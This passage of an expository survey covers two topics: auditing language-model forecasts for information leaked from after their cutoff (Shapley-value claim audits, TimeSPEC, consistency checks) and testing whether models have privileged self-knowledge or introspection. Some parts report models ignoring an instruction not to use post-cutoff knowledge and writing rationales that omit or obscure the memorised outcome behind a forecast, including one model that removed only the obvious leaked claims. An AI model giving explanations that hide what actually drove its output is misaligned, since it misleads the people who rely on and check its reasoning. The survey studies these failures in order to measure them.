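The researchers also found that human forecasters, who were reading current news each time, did almost equally well on the earlier and later questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. A model using no information from after 2022 would be forecasting about a year ahead on the earlier questions and more than two years ahead on the later ones. It would probably do worse on the later ones, so part of the remaining 52% of the gap may not come from a failure to follow the instruction.

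### Auditing a rationale claim by claim

A tester can check a rationale more thoroughly by dating every claim in it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents a way to do this that also measures how much each claim affects the forecast, since a leaked detail matters less if it doesn't change the forecast.

First, a language model splits the rationale into separate claims. The program then finds the earliest date on which each claim could have been public. A definition has no date, so it can't be a leak, but a statement of the outcome is always a leak. For most other claims, the program searches for sources and uses their publication dates, because models sometimes get the date wrong. One question asked whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, and the model was supposed to have no information from after 1 September 2018. It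 dated the settlement with the regulator to late August, but the settlement was announced on 29 September.

To measure a claim's influence, the program shows the model different selections of the claims and records how the forecast changes. Let v(S) be the improvement in the forecast when the model sees only the claims in the set S. With n claims in the set N, the *Shapley value* of claim i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

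where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out claim i. This is the average difference the claim makes when it is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among players.

The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that belongs to leaked claims:

leakage rate = Σ_i |φ_i| · ℓ_i / Σ_i |φ_i|,

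where ℓ_i is 1 if claim i is a leak and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a model forecasts whether a parliament will ratify a treaty, and its rationale includes the claims that the government has a small majority (claim A) and that the president signed the ratified treaty (claim B). Only claim A was public before the chosen date. Without either claim, the model gives ratification a 50% probability.

| Claims the model sees | Forecast | Improvement |
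|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 |
| A only | 60% | 0.10 |
| B only | 90% | 0.40 |
| Both | 95% | 0.45 |

A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.075. B adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its value is 0.375. The leakage rate is 0.375 / 0.45, or 83%, although only one of the two claims is a leak.

A rationale with 20 claims has over a million possible selections, so for long rationales the program tests a sample of up to 1,200.

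#### What the audit found

Zhang and colleagues audited forecasts by Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs and 827 settled after them. The second group is a control, since the models can't have learned those outcomes in training. The table shows the range of leakage rates across the three models.

| Method | Settled before the cutoffs | Settled after the cutoffs |
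|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Instruction, then the model reviews its own claims | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Date-filtered search with every claim checked | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The low figures at the top of the last column show that the audit rarely raises false alarms. The third row fits the evidence that date-filtered search still returns later pages. TimeSPEC, Zhang and colleagues' method in the last row, discards leaked claims, searches again and has the model forecast again from the claims that remain. On the earlier questions, it cut the leakage rate by more than 80% compared with ordinary date-filtered search and worsened Brier scores by at most 0.015.

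Models relied on leaked claims more in some tasks than in others. In one test, Qwen3.5 ranked groups of five American shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, a period that began before anyone knew about Covid-19. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect one 1. The model scored 0.724 with date-filtered search, when 73% of the influence on its predictions came from leaked claims, and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, when 12% did. When it predicted US Supreme Court decisions, switching from date-filtered search to TimeSPEC lowered its score only from 0.835 to 0.818. Most of what helps to predict a ruling, such as earlier cases and the oral arguments, is public beforehand.

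For basketball players' salaries, predictions even improved when leaked claims had less influence. With the instruction alone, leaks accounted for 58.5% of the influence and the model scored 0.635. With TimeSPEC, leaks accounted for 12.8% and the score rose to 0.695, probably because search had supplied comparable contracts that were public at the time.

#### Knowledge that the rationale leaves out

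An audit of stated claims can't detect knowledge that a model uses without stating it, because the claims' Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the forecast with all the claims and the forecast with none. Suppose a model has memorized that the parliament ratified the treaty, and therefore forecasts 90% before it is given any claims. The facts in its rationale were all public at the time, and they raise the forecast to 92%. The audit divides the 2 points among those facts and gives a leakage rate of 0%, because the calculation leaves out the memory behind the other 90 points.

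A rate of 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore mean that it used almost no leaked knowledge, or that it used some and rarely said so. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* makes the second possibility hard to dismiss, because the models it tested kept an advantage even though almost all their rationales showed no sign of leaked knowledge.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how little of a forecast's basis a model has to state. Qwen3.5 ranked five health-care companies for the same six months and got the order exactly right, with Moderna first. Its rationale discussed the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine, and the leakage rate was 55.7%. After the model reviewed its own claims, it dropped the most explicit references and the rate fell to 30.5%, but it still put Moderna first and only swapped the last two companies. Two less obvious leaks remained, including an allusion to vaccine development.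 If the model had dropped those too, it could have kept the same ranking with a leakage rate of zero.

TimeSPEC has the same weakness. The model making the final forecast receives only the question and the approved claims, but it still has the same memory as before. Unchecked knowledge could therefore influence the forecast, although Zhang and colleagues say it can't. Some of the score of 0.613 on shares, which they describe as what an honest analyst could have achieved in December 2019, may come from memories of 2020 that the model did not write down. A low leakage rate is a reason for confidence only if another test, such as a comparison with a model that can't know the outcomes, also finds no leak.

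### Checking forecasts against each other

Testers can also ignore the rationale and check whether a forecaster's probabilities are logically consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules for this, including the four below.

| Questions | Rule for the probabilities |
|---|---|
| An event A, and A not happening | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| The same event in different words | The two must be equal |
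| A, and an event B that must happen if A does | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| A, B, both of them, and at least one of them | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that a government will fall this year and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it won't. If the forecaster is willing to bet at these odds, someone can sell them a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the government falls, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it survives. The forecaster pays $1.10 and gets back $1, whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added to less than 1, the other person could have made a sure profit by buying the tickets instead.

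Brier scores lead to the same conclusion. If the government falls, the two forecasts have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.25, a total of 0.41. Had the forecaster lowered both by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, they would have summed to 1 and the total error would have been 0.405. If the government survives, the total is 0.61 for the original pair and 0.605 for the consistent pair. The consistent pair scores better either way, so we can tell that the original pair was flawed without knowing the outcome.

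A failed check can also expose an unfaithful rationale. The two questions about the government are equivalent, so the forecasts can conflict only if something other than the content of the questions affected at least one of them. For example, the forecaster might tend to favour "yes" however the question is worded. If both rationales mention only the government's majority, they omit part of what determined the answers. With language models, random variation between answers can also produce a conflict, so a tester should ask each question several times.

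Passing the checks shows much less. A forecaster who says 0.99 for an event and 0.01 for its negation is consistent but may be wrong. Someone who answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes the first check without knowing anything, and a developer can make any system pass it by asking only one of the two questions and subtracting the answer from 1 to get the other. Leakage can even make a forecaster more consistent, because a model that has memorized every outcome can assign a probability of 1 to what happened and 0 to what didn't, which satisfies all four rules.

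### What accurate human forecasters write

Accurate human forecasters tend to write different rationales from less accurate ones. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used computer text analysis to compare rationales from several forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations and tried to reconcile them. They also used comparison classes more often, for example by considering how often similar governments had fallen. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made other people's rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

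These findings are about which forecasters do well on average, so they don't show that any particular rationale is faithful. Someone might reach a number by intuition and look up the comparison class afterwards. Still, the style of a person's rationale gives some indication of their skill, because finding a suitable comparison class and thinking through the opposing case take effort that often improves the forecast.

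The same style is a less reliable sign of how a forecast was made when it comes from a language model, since the model can produce it whether or not it played any part in the forecast. The Gemini model that gave a 4% chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine cited a comparison class, as a superforecaster might, but the outcome was probably in its training data. A reader who judged the model's reasoning by the standards that work for people would be relying on a spurious cue.

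## Testing self-prediction against an outside predictor

A tester can also ask a model in advance what it will do, then run it and compare the result with the prediction. A *self-prediction* is a system's prediction of its own answers, success, internal states or conduct. Self-predictions are usually easy to check, but a correct one is weak evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself.

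Suppose a model correctly predicts that its answer to 9 × 4 will end in a 6. Any competent model would make the same prediction, because it only requires multiplication. A model can also be right about itself because its maker trained it on the fact, as when GPT-4o says that it is GPT-4o.

Some self-predictions succeed just because one outcome is much more common than the others. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome, which gives this model a skill of zero.

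They also found cases where general competence leads to the wrong self-prediction. GPT-5.5 solved a school maths problem correctly, answering 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, it answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials. When asked separately whether the statement would change its answer, it answered no. A good solver would have ignored the statement, so a model would make this mistake if it predicted its own answer by working out what a good solver would do.

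### The test for privileged access

*Privileged access* is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same input lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. A person usually knows whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while a friend has to rely on what the person says and does.

To test a model for privileged access, researchers use a different model, the outside predictor, as a control. They give both models the same information about the first model's behaviour, then ask both to predict what it will do in new cases. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the outside predictor does.

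In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and asked the same question, does not. Suppose a model reports that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could have drawn the same conclusion from them, so the report probably isn't introspective. The report could be introspective if the training data contained no such evidence.

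### Training two models to predict one

Binder and colleagues tested this with questions about hypothetical situations. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the sequence "sheep, lion, cow" with another animal. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the sequence. Other properties included whether a number would be even and whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

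The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers ran a model on many prompts and recorded what it did.
2. They trained the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, with its own recorded behaviour as the correct answers.
3. They ran the trained model again, because the training had slightly changed its behaviour, and trained a second model to predict this new behaviour. The second model got the same number and mix of examples.
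4. They tested both models on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training. For example, a model trained to predict the second letter of its continuation of a Wikipedia sentence had to predict the second letter of the next animal in a list.

Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The second models did much worse.

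| Model being predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, so a lack of general ability can't explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, so the advantage wasn't due to one model being easy to predict. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, was only 0.8 percentage points better at predicting itself than its outside predictor was.

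Giving the second model more examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. The definition requires the second model to have all of the first model's training data, but in the experiments it did not. The researchers assumed that thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour were roughly as good for this purpose.

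They also checked whether the models knew how variable their own answers were. Suppose a model, when asked for an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Training had used only each model's most likely answer. Even so, the average error in Llama's stated probabilities on this task fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it was trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's. Llama's advantage was not clear for every property, and it disappeared when the question was which of several options Llama would choose.

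#### Changing the model's behaviour

A model might predict itself well by memorising a description of itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, using 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts. This changed how it answered other prompts. Asked which country comes after France, Japan and Portugal, it might now say China instead of Somalia. None of the new training examples were hypothetical questions, so the model was never shown how its new behaviour would affect the answers to such questions.

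On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. But the update was far from complete, and the model started to lose its ability to predict itself when trained on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

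#### Where the models failed

The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the property depended on a long response. They failed to predict whether their film review would be favourable, what they would name a story's main character, or how long a response would be.

In another test, Llama had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama got 74.5% right, where guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, got 76.5%, so Llama's score alone does not show self-knowledge.

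The training also had little effect on other tests of self-knowledge. GPT-4o got better at a task that involved predicting its own next words, but it didn't consistently improve on other questions about itself and its situation. It also got no better at coordinating its answers with another copy of itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the successes came from *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second letter of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain the failures on long responses, because a model can't work through a whole film review before writing its first word. The researchers did not look inside the models to check.

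### Keeping the prediction away from the behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked for the prediction in one conversation and observed the behaviour in another. In a single conversation, the model could have made its prediction come true. Suppose a tester asks a model whether the next number it names will be even. The model answers yes, the tester asks for a number, and the model answers 4. Its earlier reply is still in the conversation, so it may have picked 4 to match. The prediction is correct, but it doesn't show that the model could predict what it would have done if it hadn't first been asked for a prediction.

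Reversing the order doesn't help, because if the model names a number first and then reports whether it was even, anyone reading the conversation can tell that too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a report as introspection only if the model couldn't have got the information by reading what it had already written.

A model tested in separate conversations can still make its predictions true by becoming more predictable during training. If it learned to answer "cat" whenever someone asked for an animal, it would predict that answer perfectly. Greater predictability can't easily explain the first model's advantage over the second, because the second model learned from the first one's behaviour after the change and could have picked up the same pattern. Binder and colleagues also repeated the retest on prompts chosen so that the model's answers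 were about as varied after the change as before. Its predictions still fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

### The similarity objection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model could predict its own answers better than other models can without introspecting. Models that learned from similar data in similar ways tend to give similar answers, so they should be fairly good at predicting each other, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Suppose Llama is asked which animal a model will name next, and it says "cat" simply because that is how it would continue the text. It will often be right about Llama and less often right about GPT-4o.

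To separate the two explanations, a tester needs an outside predictor that is almost the same as the model. If the model still predicts itself better than that predictor does, similarity can't explain much of the advantage.

Song and colleagues used 21 open models, including versions of the same model whose training had started from different random numbers. They did not train the models to predict themselves. Instead, they compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model prefers, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

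direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The other way is to ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly it favours one reply over the other. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match any other model's.

For every pair of models A and B, including pairs in which A and B were the same model, the researchers calculated the correlation between A's replies and B's probabilities. They used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy sentence pairs could not have revealed a difference.

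The models seemed to have a slight advantage over unrelated models in predicting themselves. The correlation was significantly lower, by 0.03, when A and B were unrelated than when they were the same model. But it did not differ significantly between a model paired with itself and a model paired with a near-twin or another member of its family. A test that used only unrelated outsiders would have shown a self-advantage without revealing that closely related models shared it.

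Song and colleagues then used a regression to adjust for how similar the two models' probabilities were. If a model had privileged access, its replies should fit its own probabilities better than similarity alone would predict. They fitted slightly worse, with adjusted correlations 0.05 lower for a model paired with itself than for either unrelated models or members of the same family. The researchers also found no sign of privileged access in a simpler task, choosing the more likely next word, even for nonsense sentences and random sequences of words that have no correct continuation.

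#### Does the objection explain the earlier result?

Song and colleagues did not repeat the experiment by Binder and colleagues, whose models also showed little ability to predict themselves before training. In Song and colleagues' study, the correlations between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model, so a small advantage in predicting oneself might have been hard to detect. They also accept that larger or closed models might give a different result.

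But the objection does apply to the earlier experiment, which did not control for how similar the models were. Retesting GPT-4o after its behaviour changed doesn't remove the problem. Training on Claude's answers changed how GPT-4o tended to respond, and this would affect its answers to hypothetical questions as well as ordinary ones. Its predictions should therefore match its new behaviour even without introspection, because the same model produces both.

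One comparison counts slightly against the objection. GPT-4o and GPT-4 come from the same company and are probably more alike than GPT-4o and Llama. Yet after training, GPT-4o predicted GPT-4 with only about 36% accuracy, little better than its 35% for Llama, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 and Llama may not be equally hard to predict and nobody measured how similar the models were. A better test would train a model nearly identical to GPT-4 on GPT-4's behaviour.

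#### Later comparisons

More recent studies have mostly not found that models predict themselves better than outside models do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model was predicted as well by the other as by itself. Zeng and colleagues improved how well three families of models answered questions about their own behaviour, but found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted the models' conduct better than they did from the same record. The similarity objection doesn't weaken these results, because similarity would have helped the model predicting itself.

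*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage with a different method. Models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict what the first models would do in related cases. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of its behaviour, even when those models were stronger. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they had already written, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't write such reasoning. But the other models all came from different families than the model they explained, so this comparison had no near-twin either.

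*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

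| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word, such as the second, in the answer it would give to a question |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of several similarly worded prompts led it to write a given text |
| Heads Up | Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can guess |

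The researchers chose open-ended tasks on which models tend to differ. For example, they generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most clearly. If all models chose the same action, an outside predictor could predict a model's choice by giving what it would choose itself.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Even Qwen3-235B, the worst self-predictor, predicted itself better than the other models did. Heads Up contributed little to the comparison because nearly all the models scored above 90%, which left little room for differences.

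This result doesn't answer the similarity objection. The outsiders were simply the other models in the benchmark, and the researchers did not adjust for how similar each one was to its target. They did adjust for two other things when they compared individual pairs of models. Some models are better predictors in general, and some are easier to predict. Their formula, applied to the logarithms of the scores, is in effect

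adjusted score = score − predictor's average − target's average + overall average.

This doesn't remove similarity, which depends on the particular pair. Suppose models A and B are near-twins, C is unrelated, and each model's accuracy depends only on how similar it is to its target:

| Predictor | Predicting A | Predicting B | Predicting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 50% |
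| C | 50% | 50% | 60% |

If we use percentages instead of their logarithms to keep the sums simple, the adjusted self-prediction scores are 2.2 points each for A and B and 8.9 for C. All three are positive, even though B predicts A at least as well as A predicts itself. The benchmark includes GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and three versions of Gemini Flash, so researchers could use it to check whether closely related models predict each other unusually well.

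The outsiders also had less information than the second models in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, because they weren't trained on the target's behaviour. The prompts Naphade and colleagues list for the word and dilemma tasks refer to what "you" will do and don't name another model as the target. If the outsiders received the same prompts, they were predicting their own behaviour, and the comparison shows only that models differ from one another.

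Another experiment by the same researchers shows why the outside predictor needs the same information as the model. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. The model then became better at predicting its first word when asked, although its training had included no questions about itself. An outside predictor that had never seen the random words could not have known them, but one trained on the same pairs of questions and words might have done just as well.

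The dilemma task includes a second comparison, which checks whether a model just reports its first reaction. The researchers measured how far two sets of probabilities were from the model's choice after reasoning. One was its prediction of that choice, and the other was its immediate answer to the dilemma. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ p · ln(p / q),

where p is the probability of each action after reasoning and q is the probability being compared with it. The divergence is zero if the two match. Suppose a model chooses action A 80% of the time after reasoning. If it predicts 70%, D is 0.03. If its immediate answer is 40%, D is 0.33.

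GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so the model was doing more than repeating its first reaction. But this comparison doesn't include an outside predictor, and another model might also be able to guess how careful reasoning would change a first reaction.

### Predicting oneself without looking inward

Even if a model predicted its own behavior better than a near-twin could, that would not show how it did so. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, and thinks this is because each has privileged access to the concepts it has learned. But he argues that the results don't show that a model is aware of how it processes anything. He prefers to call this ability *self-modelling* and to reserve "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states.

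People can predict their own responses by imagining the situation. A person who is asked how they would respond to "Knock, knock" can imagine hearing it and notice that "Who's there?" comes to mind. They use their own habits to make the prediction without examining how those habits work. Self-simulation in a language model could work the same way.

A model could also have a separate mechanism for answering questions about itself. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which a model's mechanism for judging whether it knew of a person or thing appeared to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about it. Such a model might correctly predict, from the unfamiliarity of a name alone, that it can't answer a question, without checking what it would retrieve.

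Naphade and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind the dilemma predictions in another model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked it to predict its reasoned choice, one of the model's later layers spread attention more evenly over the text than when they asked for an immediate answer. Copying this wider attention into the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two. They suggest that the wider attention leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, at least part of the improvement came from thinking harder about the dilemma, which doesn't require the model to examine itself.

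Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is favourable, but this doesn't mean it is examining those states. Strong introspection would also require it to represent facts about them, such as that it had reached an answer by guessing. A model that simulates itself and one that inspects itself would both predict their own behaviour better than an outside predictor, so the comparison by Binder and colleagues can't be used to distinguish them.

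Whether a self-prediction counts as privileged also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require it to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, the second models could learn from thousands of examples but couldn't run the first model on the test prompts. A person with access to Llama could do that using about as much computation as it takes to ask Llama to predict itself. They would nearly always get the right answer, while Llama's own predictions were right less than half the time.

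## Cues in the input that can pass for self-knowledge

Suppose a tester asks a language model whether it can name the capital of France, and then whether it can name the mayor of a small French town in 1911. The model correctly says yes to the first and no to the second. Anyone who read the questions could have predicted the same results by judging how hard each would be for anybody to answer. Several abilities that looked like self-knowledge may require only cues in the input, such as a question's general difficulty.

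### Predicting one's own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence in two ways. They recorded the probability it gave to an answer being correct when shown the question and the answer, and the probability it gave to knowing the answer when shown only the question. The models judged their answers to multiple-choice questions fairly accurately, and many later studies treated this kind of confidence as a form of self-knowledge.

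When a model's accuracy varies by subject, predictions based on the subject alone can also pass for self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A predictor can do well by identifying each question's subject, even if it cannot distinguish the history questions the model can answer from those it can't.

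Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on a large set of exam questions. Given only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. In one comparison, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Given the answers as well, Qwen was better at predicting both models' success, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

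Those two percentages are weak evidence on their own. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. AUC is more informative because always predicting success scores only 0.5. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, and its AUC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence. This shows how well an outside model can do without any private information Llama may have. It doesn't show that Llama has none, because the small model had training that Llama lacked.

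Models may predict each other well because they tend to get the same questions right. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. So a model that could predict its own success perfectly would also be right about the other model's success on about 80% of the factual questions if it assumed that the two were alike.

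To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They made the predictions with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on each model's *activations* (the numbers inside the network as it reads a question), instead of asking the models. Across all the questions, a probe on another model's activations usually predicted a model's success about as well as a probe on its own. Where the models differed, the probe on the model's own activations was about 5% better for factual questions, but no better for maths.

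This is some of the best evidence that a model has private information about what it knows. Recalling a fact depends on what the model has memorised, whereas any model may be able to tell how hard a maths problem is. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because on these questions any information in the outsider's activations about its own success leads to wrong predictions about the model. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model can use the information when asked.

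#### Accuracy and consistency

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model estimated the probability it would give to the correct option. On topics left out of training, the correlation between the estimates and the actual probabilities averaged 0.73. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04.

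The estimates often followed something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues also measured each model's *consistency*, or how strongly it favours one option, whether right or wrong. With M options and a probability p for each,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p log p.

Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it divides that probability evenly among the options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

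For one model trained on medical questions, its confidence estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was often confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. For arithmetic, where the test questions were close to the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic faced questions about science or medicine, their estimates went back to following consistency.

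Yax and colleagues compare the accurate estimates to those of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. Consistency is a better candidate for self-knowledge because it describes the model's own leanings. But Yax and colleagues didn't ask another model to make the same predictions, and all models will tend to answer a question consistently if it is easy for all of them.

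*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) includes such a comparison for models that answer questions about images. The researchers trained each model on its own past accuracy or on another model's, then asked it about kinds of task left out of the training. A model trained on its own results learned how good it was overall, but it learned no more about which kinds of task it would find hard than it did when trained on another model's results.

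### Guessing the temperature

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then picks one at random. The *temperature* is a setting that controls how random this choice is. If z_i is the model's score for word i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking that word is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2.

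Comşa and Shanahan (2025) asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as modest introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had affected the answer. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues object that this standard would also count it as introspection when a person wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else had used on them, and reports a fever.

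They repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) than after writing about elephants.

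Song and colleagues then gave other models the sentences, along with the kind of sentence requested, and asked for the same judgement. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the outsiders. The test shows that the models judged the temperature by the style of the sentence, a poor cue available to any reader. It doesn't show that outsiders can work out the temperature, because neither group did better than chance.

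A model is unlikely to be able to detect its temperature by introspection. Temperature takes effect after the network has produced its scores, so it affects the model only through the words that the program picks.

### Labels computed from activations

Researchers can also ask a model about its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and used them to give each sentence one of two labels. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. They took its success as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

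Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. Ji-An and colleagues had made some of the labels by finding the direction in which the activations varied most and splitting the sentences into two groups along it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the vectors that represent individual words before the network processes them. The classifier did as well as the model or better.

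Other labels came from a probe trained to distinguish good conduct from bad. A model could predict these by judging the conduct in each sentence and ignoring its own activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the good and bad labels before training the probe, so that its output still depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell to about that of always giving the more common label.

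They found the same weakness in a test of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that test, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads a text that names Rome instead. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the true answer and 42% about the false one. A classifier that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" got 57% and 50%. The classifier had no information about the conflict, so it may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

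Like the Alzheimer's test on silences, these classifiers show only that a cue was available. The shuffled labels are better evidence that the model used it, but they are not conclusive, because a model with some access to its activations might still fail to find an arbitrary pattern in them from a few examples.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations when asked to, but their models could do this by writing a sentence with the right meaning. *In-Context Neurofeedback* removed that option by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with a score after each turn that depended on their activations. In some settings the models moved their activations in the rewarded direction, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets.

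### Injected concepts

Lindsey used a design in which the model can't work out the answer from the text. To find the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its mind, and asked whether it noticed one. The text was the same in every trial, but he added the "dust" pattern to the model's activations in some trials and nothing in others.

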